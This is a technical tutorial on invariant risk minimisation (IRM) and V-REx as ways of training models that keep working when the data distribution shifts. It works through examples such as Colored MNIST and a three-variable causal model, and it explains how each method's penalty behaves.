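# Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx under distribution shift, and their limits when the shift is gradual

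## Why models fail when conditions change, and what training environments offer

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are methods for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. Both add a penalty to ordinary training when the model behaves differently from one source to another, in the hope that whatever stays stable across the sources will also hold in unsampled conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed IRM, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposed V-REx.

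Suppose most photographs of cows in a training set show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand. A neural network can get very low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then miss a cow standing on a beach. Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx respond to this kind of failure. Arjovsky and colleagues took the example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports how a commercial image tagger labelled pictures of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea.

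Beery and colleagues also measured the effect, using camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or motion) in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations. It misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from other locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations, so the backdrop is probably not the whole problem. Lighting and camera type also change with location.

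### Risk, environments and two kinds of shift

An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country or one camera, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. Given a loss $\ell$ that scores each single prediction, the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

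If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and minimises the average loss. This works well in-distribution, meaning on test data from the same environments. However, a low average loss in training does not guarantee a low loss on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from other environments.

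Pooling also discards information about which associations change between environments. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another. If the two sets are pooled in equal parts, all we can see is a single association of 85%. If we keep them separate, we can see that the association with pasture varies while the shape of a cow stays the same. Pasture is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

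Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation of label to input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays fixed. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ itself. The same change can be either one, depending on which inputs we consider. People still call a cow on a beach a cow, so in a collection with more beaches the relation of the label to the whole image is unchanged, and the shift is covariate shift. But the relation of the label to the background colour has changed, so for a model that relies on background it is concept shift. Arjovsky and colleagues grant that when people label images by looking at them, $P(Y \mid X)$ is often stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expect more from invariance when the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

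### The worst-case goal

OOD generalisation needs a target, and the usual one is the largest risk over all environments that might occur:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and many others, including hypothetical ones. Its size limits what a predictor can guarantee. In a problem with two classes, a predictor that errs on a share $r$ of cases in one environment errs on a share $1-r$ in an environment with the same inputs and every label swapped. The larger of $r$ and $1-r$ is at least one half. So if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every possible environment, no predictor can guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing.

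Some assumption has to tie the test environments to the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow arbitrary changes to variables other than the label. They require the expected label, given its direct causes, to stay the same, and the noise in the label to stay within a finite range.

A model can fail on test data that lie where there were no training data, even if the rule for the label stays fixed. A theorem in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows this for linear classification in which the invariant features are bounded and separate the classes cleanly in training. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee generalisation if those features may take new values at test time. Intuitively, many boundaries fit such training data perfectly but disagree further out. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization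 Fail?*, therefore assume that the training environments together cover every value of the causal features. They also assume that if two causes can produce the same input, they give the same distribution of labels. These assumptions make generalisation possible, but Vuong and colleagues argue that with few training environments, one cannot verify the further conditions that would guarantee it.

### Direct causes as the stable part

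Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, described which relations should survive a change of conditions, a statistical idea that IRM later built on. A variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on the variable itself.

A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues makes this concrete:

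$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Let $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, or 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Least squares gives $X_2$ most of the weight because $X_2$ is nearly a copy of $Y$. If $X_2$ is fixed at a million in a new environment, the regression on both variables predicts a value above 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ predicts $Y$ as well as before.

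Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, turns the idea into a procedure:

1. For every subset of the candidate predictors, test whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in every environment.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all the surviving subsets.

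If the tests have significance level $\alpha$ and the true causes satisfy the invariance assumption, the procedure reports no false causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, though it may well report no causes at all. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the data with interventions than in the data without, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Conditional on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes and that gene is a possible cause. The procedure reports it only if every set that passes includes it.

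With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set of variables always passes. The subsets that pass therefore have no variable in common, and the method identifies no causes. Using several environments helps because adding one can enlarge the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it.

Invariant causal prediction does not extend to images. Twenty candidate variables already have more than a million subsets, and Arjovsky and colleagues object that a causal graph among pixels makes little sense. The residual test is also too strict for their small model, where the noise in $Y$ differs between environments, so even the correct set $\{X_1\}$ fails. IRM still looks for invariance, but in features that the model learns.

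### Guarding against the worst training environment

Another approach leaves causes aside and changes only how training weighs the environments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the risk of the worst group in the training data:

$$\min_f \max_{g} R^g(f).$$

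The groups can be environments or any other division known in advance. The objective is meant to make the model do well on every mixture of the groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographed birds on water or land backgrounds. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed waterbirds on land. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO needed strong regularisation to help much, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss left in any group. With a heavy penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% on the worst group. This is higher than ERM's 60.0% without the penalty, which is the fairer comparison because ERM fell to 21.3% with it.

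However, the training data contained all four combinations of bird and background. Group DRO protects against a change in their proportions, but not against a combination or a strength of correlation that no mixture of the training groups can produce. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the group DRO solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks, which makes it ERM with different weights. In the model with $X_1$ and $X_2$, every such weighting leaves the coefficient of $X_2$ between 0.91 and 0.95.

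### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, which much of the later work reuses, to test whether a method can handle distributions that are not mixtures of the training environments. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, and then flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. Last, they colour the image red or green according to the final label, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

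| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Accuracy using colour only | Accuracy using shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |

A model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. Even if it reads every digit correctly, and so always recovers the preliminary label, the final label differs from that one in a quarter of cases, and the digit's shape doesn't show which. A model with training accuracy well above 75% must therefore either use colour or have memorised examples.

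Even when a model can use both cues, colour decides every prediction. In the two training environments pooled equally, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they conflict, the odds in favour of colour are $0.85 \times 0.25$ to $0.15 \times 0.75$, or nearly two to one, so the best pooled predictor follows colour and uses shape only to adjust its confidence. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) worked this out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* for a version with two bits of input, one for the digit's class and one for the colour. In the test environment, the ERM solution is wrong 90% of the time and has a squared loss of 0.985, against 0.375 for the best shape-only predictor and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero, midway between the two labels.

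Group DRO also relies on colour, because even in the training environment where colour is less reliable, predicting from colour gives the wrong label in 20% of cases, compared with 25% for shape. Mixtures of the training environments cover only rates of disagreement between colour and label from 10% to 20%, while the test rate is 90%.

The label noise makes the task hard. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly in every environment, and ERM could in principle find a rule with no error anywhere.

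### When nobody has drawn the boundaries

Each training image in Colored MNIST is labelled with its environment, but a lot of real data has only a date. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembles several such datasets, including 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, from which a model has to predict the student's gender. Fashions and social norms changed over those decades, but there is no year in which one environment stops and the next begins, and two neighbouring points in time may have the same distribution. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cloud computing, where a model has to predict processor load across times of day and dates of the year. The camera-trap data also drifted over time. Beery and colleagues took their training images from even days and their same-location test images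 from odd days, because splitting at a single date brought in seasonal changes in vegetation and species.

Covariate shift and concept shift can both happen gradually. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines both for change over time, calling concept shift "concept drift", and adds label shift, a change in how common each label is. Gradual shift has no division into environments. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that when change is continuous, the boundaries between distributions are not well defined.

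Methods that need environments require someone to divide the record into time slices. Peters and colleagues show that one may split data on a variable that the label does not influence, and a date usually qualifies. The split yields a usable invariance only if the relation between the label and its causes stays the same over time. Peters and colleagues also note that merging environments leaves more data for each test but less variation from which to identify the causes. A wide time slice can average away the change that would expose a spurious feature, while a narrow one may hold too few examples to estimate a risk. Lin and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which every example has its own timestamp and each environment contains a single example. Merging neighbouring slices sensibly would require some knowledge of how the spurious feature varies over time, which is usually unavailable.

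## How invariant risk minimisation works

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns each input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. In a neural network, $\Phi$ could be every layer except the last, and $w$ the last layer. ($w$ is called a classifier even when the task is regression.) The aim is to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

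### Two levels of optimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues write this aim as a constrained problem over the set of training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The inner level is the constraint. For fixed features $\Phi$, it finds the classifiers with the lowest risk in each environment separately. A pair $(\Phi, w)$ satisfies the constraint only if $w$ is among those classifiers in every environment. The outer level then picks the pair with the lowest total risk from those that satisfy the constraint. The outer level is needed because useless features can also satisfy the constraint. For example, if both labels are equally common in every environment, a representation that maps every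 image to the same number satisfies it.

ERM does not have this constraint. Its classifier only has to be the best one for the pooled data, so it may be slightly wrong in each individual environment. With a single training environment, IRM and ERM give the same solution because the ERM solution already satisfies the constraint.

### Why this means matching the expected label

Take all the inputs that share one feature value $h$. The classifier has to give them all the same output, say $c$. With squared loss, the expected loss on these inputs in environment $e$ is

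$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - Y^e)^2 \mid \Phi(X^e)=h\right] = \left(c - m^e(h)\right)^2 + \text{Var}\left(Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h\right),$$

where $m^e(h)$ is the expected label given $h$. The choice of $c$ affects only the first term, so the best output is $m^e(h)$. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments only if $m^e(h)$ is the same in both. With cross-entropy loss and labels $-1$ and $1$, the best output is the log-odds $\log\frac{1+m^e(h)}{1-m^e(h)}$. This rises strictly with $m^e(h)$, so the condition is the same. Kamath and colleagues prove the converse as well: if the expected labels match for every feature value that occurs in both environments, a single optimal classifier exists.

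In Colored MNIST with labels $-1$ and $1$, the expected label given the digit's shape is $\pm 0.5$ in both training environments. Given the colour, it is $\pm 0.6$ in the first and $\pm 0.8$ in the second, so colour does not satisfy the invariance condition. The two-bit version has only four possible inputs, and Kamath and colleagues checked every way of grouping them. Three groupings satisfy the condition, and they lead to two predictors, one that uses shape alone and one that always outputs zero. The outer minimisation selects the shape predictor because its risk is lower.

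The condition concerns only the mean of the label, so the noise may differ between environments. This matters for the small model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Write $s$ for the variance that is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The least-squares coefficients are:

| Regression of $Y$ on | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

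Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM accepts $X_1$ here, because the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments.

However, the invariance condition does not restrict feature values that occur in only one environment. If the inputs of two environments never overlap, a representation that keeps them apart satisfies the condition whatever else it contains.

### From a constraint to a penalty

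Solving the problem directly would mean refitting a classifier in every environment after every change to $\Phi$. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the two-level problem as highly non-convex and difficult to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

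Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. It remains to choose $\mathbb{D}$, and they begin with a linear classifier and squared loss. The best classifier in one environment then has a formula,

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right],$$

and the obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$.

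It turns out to be a bad choice. In the three-variable model, let the features be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the number $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation passes on. The right value is $c = 0$. For any other $c$, least squares divides the second coefficient by $c$ to give $X_2$ its usual weight, and the squared distance is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

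With $s = 10$, this distance is 1.65 at $c = 1$, about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$, $X_2$ is gone and $w$ is optimal, so the distance is zero. The penalty therefore grows without bound as the representation approaches the right one, then drops abruptly when $c$ reaches 0. Gradient descent would push $c$ away from 0. Arjovsky and colleagues tried regularising the regression heavily, but this did not fix the problem.

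The culprit is the matrix inverse, which one can remove by multiplying through:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ solves the normal equations, the least-squares condition that the prediction error times each feature averages to zero. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, which is smooth in $c$ and has its minimum at $c = 0$.

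### Fixing the classifier at 1

The new penalty, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$, can be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 and the classifier by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. Repeating this rescaling drives the penalty toward zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. This costs nothing in what the model can express, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. It also turns out that the fixed classifier can be very simple. Consider a linear predictor with weights $v$. They prove that one can split $v$ into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

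$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes as one scales up the whole predictor. It is therefore enough to check whether rescaling the output would lower the risk in any environment, and a single number can serve as the classifier. Kamath and colleagues extend this to nonlinear representations, where a linear classifier on any number of features allows exactly the same predictors as a single number does.

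For squared loss, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is one quarter of the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. That gradient also exists for other differentiable losses, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

In IRMv1, $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. To compute the penalty, one multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$, differentiates the risk with respect to $w$, and evaluates the result at $w = 1$. A penalty weight of zero gives ERM. As the weight goes to infinity, the solutions approach those of IRM with a linear classifier. IRMv1 is still the form of IRM people typically use, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to text classification.

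In classification the output is a log-odds, so raising $w$ above 1 makes every prediction more confident. A colour-only predictor fitted to the pooled Colored MNIST data gives its chosen label a probability of 85%. It is right 80% of the time in the first environment, where lower confidence would reduce the risk, and 90% of the time in the second, where higher confidence would. The derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is therefore $+0.087$ in the first and $-0.087$ in the second. These cancel in the pooled data, so rescaling the predictor would not improve it under ERM, but the IRMv1 penalty squares each derivative before adding them. A shape-only predictor that gives its chosen label a probability of 75% has a derivative of zero in both environments. However, it has a higher risk than colour-only, whose squared derivatives are small, so it does better on the IRMv1 objective only if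 the penalty weight is above about 19.

A zero gradient does not guarantee that a classifier is optimal. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, point out that the risk in deep learning is usually not convex in the classifier, so a zero gradient could even mark a maximum. This does not seem to be a problem for IRMv1 with squared or cross-entropy loss, because the risk is then convex in the number that multiplies the output, however complicated $\Phi$ is. A more serious problem is that being the best among all rescalings is a much weaker requirement than being the best among all classifiers. Kamath and colleagues construct cases in which this difference leads to the wrong predictor.

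### Estimating the penalty from two mini-batches

Training on mini-batches needs care because the penalty is the square of an expected derivative. Estimating the derivative from $b$ examples and squaring the estimate overestimates the penalty, on average, by the variance of a single example's derivative divided by $b$.

This bias can change which predictor appears to have the lower penalty. In the three-variable model, the true penalty summed over the two environments is 0 for the predictor $X_1$ and 8 for the predictor $X_2$. The derivative for a single example has variance $4s^2$ for $X_1$ and $8(s+1)$ for $X_2$. With batches of 100, the naive estimate of the summed penalty averages 20 for $X_1$ and about 10.6 for $X_2$, so the invariant predictor, $X_1$, looks worse.

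Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent mini-batches, $i$ and $j$, from the same environment and multiplying their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell\left(w \cdot \Phi(X^{e,i}_k), Y^{e,i}_k\right) \cdot \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell\left(w \cdot \Phi(X^{e,j}_k), Y^{e,j}_k\right).$$

The expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, so this estimate is unbiased. The paper's formula omits the factor $1/b$, so it estimates $b$ times the penalty. The paper's sample code computes a slightly different unbiased estimate by shuffling the data from an environment, splitting them into two halves and multiplying the mean gradients of the halves. Either estimate can be negative on a given batch, although the true penalty is never negative.

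### The penalty in the three-variable model

Let the predictor be $aX_1 + bX_2$. With squared loss, the derivative in the environment with variance $s$ is

$$2\left[s\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2\right].$$

For this to be zero at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the expression in round brackets and $b^2$ must both be zero. When $b = 0$, the expression in round brackets reduces to $a^2 - a$, which is zero for $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments only at $(0, 0)$, the predictor that always outputs zero, and $(1, 0)$, the causal rule $X_1$. A single environment would not be enough, because its penalty is zero on a whole ellipse of pairs $(a, b)$, including the ERM solution for that environment.

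| Predictor | Total risk | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 30 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 8 |
| Always zero | 60 | 0 |

When $X_1$ is used to predict $Y$, the error is the noise in $Y$, which has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The spurious feature $X_2$ has a smaller error, because its own noise has variance 1 in both environments. Averaged over the two, its mean squared error is one fifteenth that of $X_1$. *Against All Likelihood*, by IRM co-author Lopez-Paz (2026), makes the general point that a model of the true data-generating process can have a higher training error than a model of spurious correlations.

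The IRMv1 objective is $2 + 8\lambda$ for $X_2$ and 30 for $X_1$, so it is lower for $X_1$ only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above 3.5.

That threshold only ranks these two predictors, and training may settle on any mixture of them. Minimising the objective over $a$ and $b$ gives:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
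| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

At a penalty weight of 3.5, where $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone both have an objective of 30, the best mixture has an objective of about 4 and relies mostly on $X_2$. No finite penalty weight removes $X_2$. At $(1, 0)$ the penalty is at its minimum, so its slope is zero, while the total risk still falls at a rate of 60 per unit of weight on $X_2$. Adding a little of $X_2$ therefore always lowers the objective. In their sample code for this kind of model, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the risk by 0.00001 but not the penalty, which amounts to a penalty weight of 100,000.

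Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same behaviour in a more general analysis. They expand several invariance objectives around the point where a model does not use a spurious feature. Some penalties eliminate reliance on the feature at a finite strength, but IRMv1's leading term only reduces it. Further terms of opposite sign make reliance change irregularly as the penalty weight grows. In their experiments with IRM the change was non-monotonic, so a larger penalty weight may not reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

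### The zero solution and non-convexity

The predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty under squared loss, because rescaling zero changes nothing. The same holds for cross-entropy when the output is a log-odds. Its objective value therefore comes only from the risk term. In the three-variable model, this is enough to rank it below $X_1$, because the total risk is 60 for the zero predictor and 30 for $X_1$, whatever the penalty weight.

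Sometimes no useful predictor satisfies the invariance constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a different variance in each environment. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, but if the model must be a multiple of $X$, the only invariant predictor is zero. Sampling noise can have a similar effect. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which shape is wrong exactly 25% of the time, and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% to imitate finite samples. With these rates, no useful predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as before for small penalty weights, but beyond some point it switched abruptly to the zero predictor. A very large penalty weight therefore reduces the use of $X_2$ in the three-variable model, but on real samples it may produce the zero predictor.

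The penalty is also non-convex, even in a linear model with squared loss. It is zero at $(0, 0)$ and at $(1, 0)$ but 125 halfway between them, at $(0.5, 0)$, and a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. The result of training can therefore depend on where it starts. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the objective has a local minimum near $-0.11X_1 + 0.06X_2$, which is almost the zero predictor. The objective is about 60 there, compared with about 25 at the best solution, and gradient descent that starts close enough to this minimum will stay there.

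*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) examines the same difficulty one example at a time. For logistic regression, the IRMv1 gradient on a single example is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a coefficient. This coefficient can become negative, in which case the update makes the prediction for that example worse. If the model gives the correct label log-odds of 0.5, this happens once the penalty weight exceeds about 3.8. The calculation is simplified, since the actual penalty averages the derivatives over an environment before squaring them, so individual examples can offset one another. But it suggests why a large penalty weight early in training, when most predicted log-odds are still small, could keep them near zero.

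In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) pursue the original constraint without a gradient penalty. They give each environment its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment, until it reaches an equilibrium where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower its environment's risk. They prove that the predictors at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. This holds for many nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not cover. The zero predictor can still be an equilibrium, so here too the risk must be used to choose between it and a useful predictor.

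## How V-REx works, and where it differs from invariant risk minimisation

V-REx penalises differences between a model's risks in the training environments. Krueger and colleagues introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* as a simpler variant of minimax risk extrapolation (minimax REx), which extends group DRO.

### From group DRO to minimax REx

Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the risk of the worst training environment, which is also the largest weighted average of the training risks:

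$$\max_e R^e(f) = \max_{\sum_e q_e = 1,\; q_e \ge 0}\; \sum_e q_e R^e(f).$$

Minimax REx also allows negative weights, down to a chosen limit $q_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e = 1,\; q_e \ge q_{\min}}\; \sum_e q_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\,q_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + q_{\min} \sum_e R^e(f),$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. The right-hand side comes from giving every environment except the worst the smallest weight allowed, and giving the worst one the rest. Setting $q_{\min} = 0$ gives group DRO. With two environments and $q_{\min} = -1$, the weights are 2 and $-1$, so the objective is the higher risk plus the gap between the two.

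Negative weights have a meaning because a model's risk is linear in the distribution of the data, so the arithmetic of mixtures also works outside their range. In Colored MNIST, weights of 8 and $-7$ on the two training environments give $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, the rate at which colour disagrees with the label in the test environment. The test risk of any fixed model is therefore 8 times its risk in the first training environment minus 7 times its risk in the second. For the ERM solution of the two-bit version, whose training risks are 0.269 and 0.167, this gives the test risk of 0.985 mentioned earlier. (The loss here is half the squared error.)

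Some combinations do not correspond to any real environment. For example, swapping the two weights would make colour disagree with the label $-60\%$ of the time. Minimax REx still includes such combinations in its maximum.

### Flattening the risk

A fixed model's risk plotted against the rate at which colour disagrees with the label is a straight line, and the two training environments are points on it. Group DRO lowers the higher point. Minimax REx also reduces the line's slope, so the risk changes less if the test environment's disagreement rate lies outside the training range. With more environments the line becomes a plane, which Krueger and colleagues call the risk plane.

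*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that it is unclear how minimax REx discovers invariant predictors. The objection is fair in general, but we can see how minimax REx does this in the two-bit example. With $q_{\min} = -3$, the weights can be 4 and $-3$, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of 50%. At that rate, colour carries no information, so no predictor has a lower risk than the best shape-only predictor, whose risk is 0.375 in every environment. That predictor is therefore the solution for any $q_{\min}$ of $-3$ or below. For values between $-3$ and 0, the solution still uses some colour.

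### The variance penalty

V-REx replaces the maximum with a variance:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right).$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean $\bar{R}$, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A weight of zero gives ERM. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the objective goes to infinity for every predictor with unequal risks. This leaves only the predictors with equal risks, and the best of these is the one with the lowest total risk.

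*Risk Variance Penalization* also objects that V-REx does not follow from the risk-extrapolation framework. However, the two objectives are closely related, as the gradient of V-REx shows:

$$\sum_e \left[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R^e - \bar{R}\right)\right] \nabla R^e.$$

Dividing the brackets by $m$ gives weights that sum to 1 and can be negative, as in minimax REx. In V-REx, these weights depend on the current gaps between the risks, so they change smoothly during training. The weights in minimax REx jump whenever a different environment has the highest risk. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and more effective in practice.

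A bracket is negative when the risk in that environment is below the mean by more than $m/(2\beta)$. Gradient descent then tries to raise the risk where the model does best. This can help, because the model may be doing well there by using a spurious feature. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, let the predictor be a weighted sum of shape and colour, each coded as $-1$ or 1. Minimising the V-REx objective gives:

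| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Risk, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.269 | 0.167 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.650 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.426 |
| Limit as $\beta \to \infty$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The risk rises in the first training environment and more than doubles in the second, while the test risk falls by more than half. Each row also solves minimax REx for some $q_{\min}$. For example, $\beta = 100$ corresponds to a $q_{\min}$ of about $-0.84$.

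Like IRMv1, and for the same reason, V-REx still relies somewhat on the spurious feature when the penalty weight is finite. The theory of Wang and colleagues predicts that V-REx reduces this reliance gradually, perhaps with a small irregularity at large weights, and their experiments agreed. Group DRO's reliance on the feature instead levelled off above zero.

### Equal classifiers and equal losses

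IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, while V-REx pushes the loss to be equal in every environment. To see how these differ, split the squared-error risk into two parts, as before:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X^e) - m^e(X^e)\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y^e \mid X^e)\right],$$

where $m^e(x)$ is now the expected label given the whole input $x$. The first part is the model's own error, and a better model would reduce it. The second part is noise that no model can remove. The noise does not depend on the classifier, so it drops out of the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. The variance in V-REx contains both parts.

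V-REx is sensitive to covariate shift because it penalises differences in risk between environments. Risk is an average over inputs, so if a model does worse on some inputs than on others, its risk changes when their proportions change. IRM does not penalise this in the same way. If $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every environment, the expected label given the whole input is also the same, so the whole input satisfies the IRM condition. The ERM solution then also solves the IRM problem, provided the model can represent this expected label.

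Suppose the input takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, as in an example from Krueger and colleagues. A second environment differs from the first only in the labels of inputs with the value 2. A third environment has twice as many 0s and correspondingly fewer 1s, with the same relation between input and label. The risks in the first and third environments differ by

$$P(X = 0)\,(L_0 - L_1),$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the average losses on the two values and $P(X=0)$ is the share of 0s in the first environment. Equal risks therefore require $L_0 = L_1$. If a small model has neglected the rarer value, V-REx makes it devote more capacity to that value. ERM would divide its capacity according to how common the values are.

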